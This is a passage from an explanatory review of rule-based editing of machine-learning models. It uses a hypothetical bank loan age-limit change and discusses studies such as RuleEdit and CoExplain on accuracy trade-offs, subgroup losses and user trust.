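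All these methods use past cases to resolve conflicts between rules. That is reasonable when two extracted rules conflict about what the data shows, but the bank's two feedback rules express policies. The old records follow the old limit, so using them would favour refusing K and every other 28-year-old.

People therefore have to set the priority. The undated lecture notes *Conflict resolution* describe a common principle in rule-based programs, which is to prefer the rule with the more specific conditions. This works for a general rule and its exception, but neither of the bank's rules is a special case of the other, so the bank has to decide whether missed repayments outweigh the new age limit. If they do, adding "no missed repayments" to the approval clause removes the conflict.

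### Labels for the affected cases

The bank next counts the applicants whose outcome the edit should determine and finds 300 in this batch. The count can expose a typing error, because an officer who entered 16 instead of 26 would see a much larger number than she expected. Three applicants would be too few to test whether the edit works.

The existing labels of these 300 people follow the old limit, so they can't be used to test the new one. Loan officers must decide each case from the files under the new policy, preferably without seeing the model's answers. Giving all 300 the rule's class would test only whether the model follows the rule as typed, as FROTE's objective does. Officers who read the files may find applicants whom the policy was supposed to exclude, which would mean the rule itself is wrong.

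For the other 9,700 applicants the old labels still apply. The bank runs the old and the new model on everybody.

| Applicants | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the rule | 300 | 120 (40.0%) | 285 (95.0%) | +165 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 8,536 (88.0%) | 8,478 (87.4%) | −58 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,656 (86.6%) | 8,763 (87.6%) | +107 |

### Why a net gain is not enough

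The edit produces 107 more correct decisions, but the bank should not accept it on that basis alone. The loss of 58 correct decisions is itself a net figure, which could be the result of 100 corrected errors and 158 new ones.

The total also depends on who applies in future. Accuracy rises by 55 points for applicants affected by the rule and falls by 0.6 points for the rest. If *s* is the share affected, the edit breaks even when 55*s* = 0.6(1 − *s*), which gives a share of about 1.1%. The share in the test batch was 3%, but if only 100 of the next 10,000 applicants fall under the rule, the bank gains 55 correct decisions and loses about 59.

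Errors also differ in cost. A wrong refusal loses the bank the interest on one loan and may seriously harm the applicant, while a wrong approval can lose the bank the whole loan. If most of the 58 are loans that people will not repay, they could cost more than the 165 corrections bring in.

If the law entitles the 300 applicants to a loan, the bank has to make the edit even when the net effect is negative, but it can still use the test to choose a method. An overlay leaves the decision unchanged for anyone who satisfies neither the old clause nor the new one, so it might avoid much of the loss that retraining caused.

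### Losses in one group

A small average loss can fall almost entirely on a few people. Suppose that 500 of the 9,700 applicants outside the rule are self-employed.

| Applicants outside the rule | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 430 (86.0%) | 380 (76.0%) |
| Others | 9,200 | 8,106 (88.1%) | 8,098 (88.0%) |

The self-employed account for 50 of the 58 lost decisions. In *What Changed?* (2021), Nair, Mattetti and colleagues cite a similar case that Bansal and colleagues documented in 2019. A system predicted which patients would return to hospital, and staff had learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients, which were very accurate. An update raised overall accuracy but introduced errors for the elderly, so staff who still relied on those predictions could make worse decisions.

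The bank should test legally protected groups and groups for which its staff rely on the model. It should also test people who fall just outside the rule, such as 28-year-olds without a master's degree, because retraining can shift their scores too. If it tests 50 groups, a few will look worse by chance, so the bank should confirm any loss on a second batch of records before rejecting the edit.

### Comparing the old and new models through rules

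Subgroup tests find losses only in the subgroups someone chose to test. Nair and colleagues, several of whom also built the overlay and FROTE, instead describe the whole change. They extract a rule set from each of the old and new models, match the rules, and show the differences.

To limit the changes in wording that correlated features can cause, Nair and colleagues use "grounding", which makes BRCG reluctant to drop a rule from the earlier set. They add this term to the loss that BRCG minimises:

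*c* × *n* × (number of old rules dropped),

where *n* is the number of cases and *c* is a setting. With 10,000 cases and *c* at 0.001, each dropped rule costs as much as 10 errors. The old age rule therefore stays unless replacing it avoids more than 10 errors.

To match the old rules with the new ones, the program calculates the similarity of every pair and chooses the set of matches with the highest total. It can measure similarity by the people the rules cover or by their wording. Suppose the old approval clause covers 800 applicants and the new one covers the same 800 plus 300 more. Their similarity by coverage is 800/1,100, or 0.73. For wording, identical conditions score 1, and conditions that differ only in their value score 0.5. If the clause has three conditions and the only change is from "age > 30" to "age > 26", the similarity is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.83.

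Overlap in the people covered and similarity in wording can disagree sharply. The rules "age > 26 AND education = Masters" and "age < 26 AND education = Masters" are worded similarly but cover none of the same people. Two rules about different but correlated features may cover almost the same people without sharing a condition. A bank that wants to know who is affected should use the overlap in people, while an officer checking whether her edit took effect will find the wording easier to follow.

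Nair and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets and three kinds of model. They picked a rule extracted from the first model and changed the labels of cases that only this rule covered, each with a probability between 50% and 100%. They then retrained the model and checked whether the comparison marked the rule as changed. It did in almost all runs when the label change was strong and *c* was small. With *c* at 0.1, old rules remained even when the data no longer supported them.

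This is close to the bank's situation, where a known rule has changed and an officer wants to see the result. But the success rate measures only whether the comparison found the planted change, so a method that also marked many unchanged rules would score just as well.

Errors in the two surrogates can also look like differences between the models. In an example with income data, a random forest and a boosted ensemble had accuracies of 80% and 84%, but their rule sets had a similarity of only 0.44. The ensemble's rules matched it on 94% of cases, while the forest's rules matched it on only 81%, so part of the apparent difference may come from errors in the forest's rules.

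Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, predict where two models disagree. They use a joint surrogate tree, which shows the differences in context, and report that it is concise and no less faithful than simpler approaches. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) uses rules for the same purpose.

The bank could do something similar with its existing tools by labeling each of the 10,000 applicants "changed" or "unchanged", depending on whether the two models agree, and running BRCG on those labels. Ideally, BRCG would return a single clause for "changed", covering people aged 27 to 30 who meet the other conditions. A second clause that includes self-employment would reveal the problem even if nobody had thought to test that group.

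### Recording an edit and removing it later

Once the bank accepts the edit, it should record the old and new clauses, the author, the reason, the test results and whether the constraint is hard or soft. The record also needs a date or a condition for removing the rule, because the reason for an edit can stop applying while the rule is still in effect.

Suppose the bank restores the age limit of 30 after a year and retrains its model on correctly labelled data, but nobody deletes the feedback rule from an overlay. The new model rightly refuses applicant G, who is 28. She still satisfies the edited clause, so the overlay changes her age to 31 and reruns the model, which approves her against the bank's current policy. The overlay keeps checking its stored rules even after the bank retrains the model, which is convenient until the policy behind those rules ends.

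A rule for a temporary policy should have an end date. For a rule that patches the model until retraining, a condition for removal works better than a date. After each retraining, the bank can run the new model without the overlay on fresh cases that the rule covers, and delete the rule once the model decides, say, 95% of them correctly. A rule that implements a legal requirement should have a review date, since automatic deletion would itself be an untested edit.

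Retraining also leaves traces, because the artificial applicants that FROTE creates and the records it relabels stay in the training data and influence every later model. If each of these rows is tagged with the number of the edit that produced it, the bank can find them when the policy ends, remove the artificial ones and restore the relabelled ones.

### RuleEdit and its warnings

The loan officer sees test results only after she has written her rule, whereas users of RuleEdit, Lee and Teo's clinical system, preview the effect of an edit while they are still choosing it.

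RuleEdit assesses videos of stroke patients who raise a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. One neural network grades the range of motion, and another grades compensation, meaning movements such as leaning the trunk to make up for a weak arm. The data consists of 300 videos of 15 stroke survivors and 60 videos of 10 healthy people. On people left out of training, the networks reached F1 scores of 83% and 81%.

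Each rule uses two thresholds to divide a measurement, such as the distance from wrist to head, into three ranges, one for each grade. The rule also gives a probability for each grade. RuleEdit selects three rules and averages their probabilities with the network's, while the network stays frozen.

Suppose the network gives the top grade a probability of 0.7 and the middle grade 0.3, and the three rules give the middle grade 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. With equal weights, the average for the middle grade is 0.55, so the combined prediction is the middle grade, although the network alone would predict the top grade. If a therapist moves a threshold and the 0.8 falls to 0.2, the average falls to 0.40 and the prediction changes to the top grade. Editing a rule changes only one of the four probabilities being averaged, so it cannot guarantee the result as a hard constraint would.

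Nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 less experienced health workers and students first graded videos alone. They then saw the network's grade, its confidence and the features behind the grade before making a final decision. In half of the trials, the screen also warned them when the rules disagreed with the network. Each half contained 14 videos, and the network was wrong on four of those 14.

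| Measure | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the network's grade | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct afterwards | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Accepted the grade when it was right | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Accepted the grade when it was wrong | 58.4% | 37.9% |

Without warnings, people did no better than the network alone, which was right on about 71% of these trials. With warnings, they did clearly better than the network, although they still accepted more than a third of its wrong grades. They also changed fewer correct judgements to wrong ones. Lee and Teo give two sets of figures for this improvement, a fall from 8.3% to 3.7% and a fall from 12.7% to 4.7%, even though their two definitions are equivalent.

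The warnings worked because BRCG fitted the rules to the therapists' labels and not to the network's predictions. When the output of such a rule differs from the network's prediction, the network may well be wrong. If BRCG had fitted the rules to the predictions, a difference would usually mean that the rules described the network badly.

Disagreement with the rules also identified the network's errors better than the network's own uncertainty did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement with the rules scored 0.64, three measures of uncertainty scored 0.46 to 0.49, and disagreement among three separately trained networks scored 0.52. These figures may overstate how well the rules do, because Lee and Teo ranked the candidate rules by their performance on held-out data. The three they chose scored 0.91, well above the networks' F1.

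### Better for one patient, worse for the others

In the second phase, the same 21 people corrected grades, selected rules and adjusted thresholds. They made six rule edits across three cases with each of two previews. Both previews showed the projected change in performance. The richer one also showed a map that placed similar cases close together and marked the positions of the cases and the centre of each grade before and after the edit.

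Lee and Teo then measured how far the feedback raised or lowered performance, in percentage points.

| Feedback applied to | Participants | Plain preview | Richer preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient concerned | all | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Patients in general | all | +2.38 | −5.05 |
| Patients in general | therapists | +5.58 | −2.95 |
| Patients in general | less experienced | 0.00 | −6.46 |

The differences between the previews are statistically significant in every row. People made much better edits for the patient they were viewing when they had the richer preview, but the same feedback made the system worse when applied more widely, although experience reduced this harm.

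The system could gain 36 points only because it did badly on these patients at first, since a performance of 83% cannot rise by more than 17 points. Participants worked on cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong, so the figure describes repairs to failures, not the improvement a typical patient would see.

Lee and Teo attribute the wider losses to trade-offs between the two grading tasks, and note that compensation has to be judged patient by patient. A threshold for shoulder movement that suits one patient may misjudge another with a different impairment. The richer preview probably encouraged people to keep adjusting until the patient's own cases looked right. Similarly, a live training score apparently led an engineer in Yang and colleagues' study to write rules that failed on new contracts.

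The map may also have made edits look better than they were. RuleEdit redraws it using the corrected labels or the updated predictions, and this kind of projection tends to pull cases with the same label together. Even a wrong edit could therefore produce a map with neat groups. Participants may also have made larger edits when they could see more, which would increase both the gains and the losses. Lee and Teo do not report how far participants moved the thresholds, so readers cannot tell these explanations apart.

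It is also unclear how much of the wider loss came from the rules, because the feedback included corrected grades as well as edited rules, and the table doesn't separate their effects. Lee and Teo pooled the corrected grades to retrain one network for everybody, and they applied each patient's rules to other patients. In an additional analysis of retraining alone, performance rose by 1.99 points for range of motion and fell by 14.92 for compensation, an average change of −6.46 points. That exactly matches the figure for the less experienced group, which suggests that retraining on corrected grades may explain much of the loss. Lee and Teo's only comment on the rules is that they transferred poorly between patients.

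They suggest updating each grading task separately, checking the feedback more strictly and resolving conflicts before pooling it. The simplest safeguard is RuleEdit's default, which applies each edit only to the patient it was written for. A preview could also show the effect on other patients as prominently as the effect on the current one. When users correct a grade, RuleEdit shows an overall figure alongside the patient's own, but they may easily ignore a number next to a map of the case they are trying to fix.

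The study involved 21 people, one arm exercise and videos of 15 stroke survivors. Lee and Teo calculated the effects of the edits afterwards instead of using the edited system in a clinic. The gap between local and global effects is large enough to take seriously, but its size could be quite different for another task. The bank's age limit should transfer better than a therapist's threshold, because the bank intends it for every applicant, whereas the therapist chose hers while looking at one patient.

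## What people's edits did to accuracy and understanding

In Lee and Teo's study, people improved a system for one patient but made it worse for others. An experiment with CoExplain, the program that turns a user's tree into a neural network, found a similar trade-off between two populations. The experiment also tested whether people could predict what the edited model would do.

### Developers reading rules

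*AIMEE* reports two user studies with 23 participants in total. Its tool is for developers who must update a model when requirements change and then explain what the new version does. Like FROTE, it retrains the model on data altered to match an edited rule. It then shows how the decision boundary has moved.

The participants interpreted the rules correctly. They described benefits and drawbacks of working with rules, and ways rules could help people collaborate on a model.

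It is encouraging that people read the rules correctly, but the tool applies edits by retraining the model, so a developer also has to check how closely the new model follows the edited rule.

### The CoExplain experiment

Chen and colleagues recruited 43 people aged 19 to 30 from 18 majors at a university. Fifteen of them, the read-only group, could view but not edit a decision tree describing the model. Fourteen, the manual group, wrote and edited trees by hand. The other 14, the assisted group, could also ask CoExplain to adjust the thresholds in their trees or rearrange the trees through further training. Everyone worked on three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease.

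Chen and colleagues created a mismatch between participants' background knowledge and the model's training data. They split the income and heart disease data by gender, and the house data by whether a house was more than 50 years old. They trained the model on one part, the original data, and extracted a guideline tree from the other, the target data. They showed this tree to all participants as background knowledge.

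The manual and assisted groups used the guideline as the starting point for their own trees, so the experiment tested writing a new model more than correcting an old one. The bank's loan officer would instead start from the model's own rules and change one threshold.

The manual group appears to be the same 14 students who took part in Chen and colleagues' earlier study of how people write rules. Both sets of participants have the labels E1 to E14, and Chen and colleagues analysed the earlier group's predictions as part of the later experiment. If they are the same people, the two studies don't confirm each other independently, and the manual group was probably not chosen at random, although the paper says it was.

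### Accuracy on two populations

| Group | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on target data | Steps between tree and guideline | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 78.9% | 49.5% | 13.74 | none |
| Manual | 59.8% | 71.4% | 3.13 | 7.18 minutes |
| Assisted | 69.9% | 75.7% | 6.64 | 3.36 minutes |

The read-only group changed nothing, so its accuracy was that of the original models, which did no better than chance on the target data. Manual editing raised accuracy on the target data by 21.9 points but lowered it on the original data by 19.1 points. Assisted editing raised it by 26.2 points on the target data and lowered it by 9.0 points on the original data.

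Whether that is an improvement depends on how many future cases resemble the target data. If these averages hold for any mixture of the two populations, a manually edited model is more accurate overall only when that share is at least 47%. For an assisted edit, the threshold is 26%.

The differences on the original data were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001). On the target data, the main effect of interface type was not significant, even though the averages differed by more than 20 points. The effect varied significantly from task to task, which makes an overall average less informative.

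The analysis of the target data also accounted for the number of editing rounds, which had a strong effect of its own. Because the read-only group had no editing rounds, this number partly indicates which group a person was in, so accounting for it may have hidden a real difference between the groups. The published analysis doesn't establish such a difference, though another analysis might well find one.

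Some of the loss on the original data was probably unavoidable. Participants could not use gender as a feature for incomes or heart disease, so the same tree had to apply to men and women even where their patterns differed. For house prices, they could use house age, so they could in principle have written separate branches for older and newer houses. But they had learned only about the target population and had little reason to try.

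The 19-point loss is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the bank's edit. An officer who lowers an age limit keeps the rest of the model, while the students' trees replaced everything the original model had learned. The loss is more relevant to a bank that asks its staff to write a complete rule set.

### What "alignment" measured

Chen and colleagues call a model aligned if it is accurate on the target data and its tree is close to the guideline by tree edit distance. By this definition, the manual group's trees were the best aligned.

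The distance measures how much of the supplied guideline people kept, which may differ from what they wanted the model to do. Submitting the guideline unchanged would have given a perfect distance of zero, while anyone who rejected it would have looked misaligned even if their tree expressed their views exactly. One student in the manual group did reject the guideline rules because they made no sense to him, and many others departed from them on purpose.

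Measuring intent would require the participants' own judgements. Researchers could ask people to decide a set of cases before editing anything, then check how often the edited model matches their decisions. The interviews provide some evidence of this kind. For example, a pharmacy student in the assisted group said the heart disease model generally followed her beliefs and the values she was using.

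The guideline is a better standard for the bank. A loan officer who implements an official age limit also got the rule from someone else, and her employer wants the model to match the policy whether or not she agrees with it.

### Predicting a model one wrote

In the forward simulation test, participants predicted the model's output for 20 cases per task, first without seeing the tree and then with it on the screen. The table shows how often they were right.

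| Task | Tree visible? | Read-only | Manual | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | no | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Incomes | yes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | no | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices | yes | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | no | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease | yes | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both editing groups did much better than the read-only group (*p* < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from each other. In every task, people who had written a tree but could no longer see it made better predictions than people looking at a tree they had been given.

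Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. Participants gave a similar explanation. One said she knew the rule well "because I created it".

However, the groups were predicting different models. The read-only group predicted a model trained on one population after studying a guideline from the other, so the guideline often misled them. The editing groups predicted models built from that guideline or from their own ideas. They could also revise their rules during the test, after seeing real cases and the correct answers, which brought the model closer to their thinking.

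The experiment therefore shows that people understand a model they wrote, but not that editing helps them understand an existing model, as the loan officer needs to do. After changing the age limit, she can easily predict that a 28-year-old with the right degree and income now passes the age test, but she may know no more than before about how missed repayments affect the model's decisions.

Researchers could separate the effect of writing a tree from the effect of having an easier tree by giving each finished tree to a second person who had no part in writing it. The experiment included no such second group. If the author predicted 90% of the decisions and the second person 89%, the advantage would come from the tree, but if the second person predicted only 70%, it would come from having written it.

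CoExplain had partly rewritten the assisted group's trees. Without the tree in view, these participants scored 84.4% on heart disease, compared with 89.2% for the manual group. With it in view, they scored slightly higher than the manual group. Perhaps people remember their own rules better but can use a partly unfamiliar tree just as well when they can see it, though the differences are too small to be sure.

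For house prices, seeing the tree raised the read-only group's score by only 0.3 points, which is puzzling. The trees matched the networks on about 97% of cases, so someone who followed the branches should have been right nearly every time, and participants had passed a screening test on reading such trees.

Participants may have followed their own judgement where they disagreed with the tree. One complained that having more bedrooms lowered the predicted price, "when logically it should be high". The size of the trees may also have contributed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed them down and made them less satisfied.

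Participants' ratings of their own understanding followed the same pattern as their scores. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for understanding the model's decisions was 0.31 in the read-only group, 1.36 in the assisted group and 1.69 in the manual group. Van der Waa and colleagues had found no significant correlation between such ratings and performance, but they compared individuals rather than group averages.

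### Time and effort

The assisted group edited for less than half as long as the manual group. Its members averaged 9.00 editing operations in 1.59 rounds, compared with 14.05 operations in 3.62 rounds for the manual group. Most operations changed the structure of the tree. Threshold changes tended to come later, and the manual group made them more often.

The saving in time may be somewhat exaggerated. Chen and colleagues asked the participants in their earlier study to think aloud while editing. If those participants were also the manual group, talking probably slowed them down. Talking is less likely to have increased the number of operations they performed, so the assistance probably did save work.

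Chen and colleagues also estimated how long labelling would take to achieve the same result. They used the guideline tree to label heart disease cases and retrained the original model on more and more of them. The model needed 148 labelled cases, about a third of the dataset, to match the average result of the assisted group. Labelling them at 6.6 seconds each would take about 16 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes of editing.

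This comparison favours editing, because the participants had already seen the tree that supplied the labels. Someone who already knows the full rule can enter it faster than they can label 148 cases by it. The bank already knows its new age limit, so the advantage is real for policy changes. But an expert who can recognise a sick patient without being able to say how has no rule to enter, and we can learn little about that situation from the estimate.

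### Trust and satisfaction

Several participants said that the model had come to reason the way they did. One member of the assisted group concluded that he could trust its predictions because they agreed with his own.

Familiarity is a poor reason to trust a model, because a model built from someone's rules will tend to agree with that person even if the rules are bad. The manual group's trees were right on only 59.8% of the original data, so anyone who trusted a tree on that data because it felt familiar would often have been misled. The evidence about trust also comes only from participants' comments, since the questionnaire asked about understanding, ease of use and how well CoExplain's suggestions matched people's own rules.

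*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports the opposite effect on trust outside rule editing. In a controlled experiment with a simulated system that detected objects in images, giving feedback lowered participants' trust in the system and their impression of its accuracy.

One possible reason is that people who have to look for mistakes remember them. A loan officer who reviews wrong refusals all morning may come to think the model is usually wrong. If she edits one rule and sees the decisions change as she wanted, she may come to think it is usually right, even though its accuracy could be the same in both cases.

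The effects of feedback also seem to depend on how subjective the task is, as Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) conclude in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. Deciding whether a picture contains a car is fairly objective, but two experienced loan officers may disagree about a borderline applicant, so the loss of trust in the image experiment may not carry over to lending.

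There is clearer evidence that people want to give feedback than there is about how giving it affects their trust. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) reports two experiments with text classifiers, one about 75% accurate and the other about 95%. Some participants saw explanations and others did not. Some could not give feedback, some could correct individual predictions, and some could tell the model which features to use. People wanted to give feedback whatever the quality of the model and whether or not they saw explanations, so demand for an editing tool does not show that the model needs editing.

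EluciDebug, which Teso and colleagues describe, was the earliest system to combine explanations with corrections. It sorted emails, showed users which words counted towards each category, and let them raise or lower a word's importance. A user whose colleague wrote to her about baseball could tell the system which words mattered, instead of only relabelling the message as personal. EluciDebug helped people understand the system's logic and adapt it to their needs more quickly. Because users adjusted weights, this result supports direct control over a model's reasoning in general rather than rules in particular.

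EluciDebug's designers drew up principles for such systems, two of which bear directly on satisfaction with rule edits. The system should always honour feedback, because users who feel ignored may stop giving it, and it should make changes easy to reverse. An overlay makes reversal easy, since the bank can delete a feedback rule at any time. But an overlay with a soft constraint can fail to honour feedback. The system still refuses K after the officer lowers the age limit, and unless the screen mentions his missed repayments, she will think the edit has failed.

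### When the user is wrong

The students who preferred their own logic to the more accurate guideline had reasons for doing so. One thought that buyers want a large living area, but that a house with a smaller one could still be expensive if it had more bedrooms. Another followed the guideline closely, but only because its logic matched hers. Sensible ideas like these can still predict house prices badly.

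How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. Unlike the bank's age limit, a rule about house prices or heart disease can be true or false, and the user's confidence in it isn't evidence that it is true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when people lack knowledge or misread a rule, the edited model can reinforce their mistakes.

Many of the students' difficulties with thresholds came from missing facts. One asked what a normal resting blood pressure was. Another believed that people could earn a high income without a degree but did not know what age to use as the cut-off. A reference range on the screen might have helped the first student. Choosing the age cut-off requires data, and tuning a cut-off to a live accuracy score risks the overfitting that Yang and colleagues suspected.

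The students often struggled to reach an accuracy they found satisfactory, even after revising their rules several times. One abandoned her rules after four rounds and started on a different set, and two others rebuilt theirs late in the process after small changes had failed.

With CoExplain's suggestions, the assisted group's trees were on average 10.1 points more accurate than the manual group's on the original data and 4.3 points more accurate on the target data, but they also moved further from the guideline.

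Chen and colleagues print one participant's edits on the income task, which show how the work was divided.

| Step | Accuracy on the training data |
|---|---|
| Participant's first tree | 66.02% |
| CoExplain's suggestion | 71.77% |
| Participant's further edits | 68.64% |
| CoExplain's suggestion | 71.89% |
| Participant's further edits | 71.77% |
| CoExplain's suggestion | 73.77% |

Each suggestion raised the accuracy, and both of the participant's later edits lowered it. This is a single example, and the suggestions come from training that optimizes accuracy on this same data, so they were likely to score better than the edits. The participant may have made the edits for good reasons that this score doesn't measure.

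People welcomed new thresholds most when they knew little about the subject. A pharmacy student accepted a suggested maximum heart rate because she was unfamiliar with the numbers. This was convenient, but her unfamiliarity also meant that she couldn't have recognised a bad suggestion. Another participant objected to a large change in a cholesterol threshold because he thought it was wrong. Someone who knew the property market complained that the house-price model was far too simple.

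Participants had more trouble with changes to a tree's structure. CoExplain removed bedrooms and bathrooms from one participant's tree, and the participant did not think the result was better. Another was confused when CoExplain suggested swapping the order of age and cholesterol. A third kept adding age to the tree for house prices, but CoExplain rejected it each time, and the participant decided it might be best to follow the AI.

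Some of the lessons people drew from such changes may have been false. The pharmacy student at first wondered why the AI gave age so little priority and later concluded that age was not a strong factor. But the tree may have done so only because a correlated feature already provided similar information.

Chen and colleagues also asked a language model to suggest minimal changes that would improve an income rule, though only as an illustration outside the user study. The model lowered the education threshold from 13 to 12 and replaced a limit of 36 working hours with 35, 38 or 40, depending on the branch. One new condition referred to "hours-per-week", although the original rule called this feature "working-hours". A program would have to detect such a mismatch before it could apply the rule.

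Participants accepted 89.74% of CoExplain's edits. This could mean that the edits were good, that people deferred to the AI, or both. One participant said they hadn't insisted on keeping the original structure because the AI would simply produce a better one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study of more than 1,500 people, who were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones, when given explanations.

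A stricter test would include deliberately bad suggestions, such as a cholesterol threshold that no doctor would use, and compare how often people accept good and bad ones. It should include specialists as well as students. The bank could run a small version of this test with its own officers by suggesting an age limit of 62 instead of 26 and counting how many notice.
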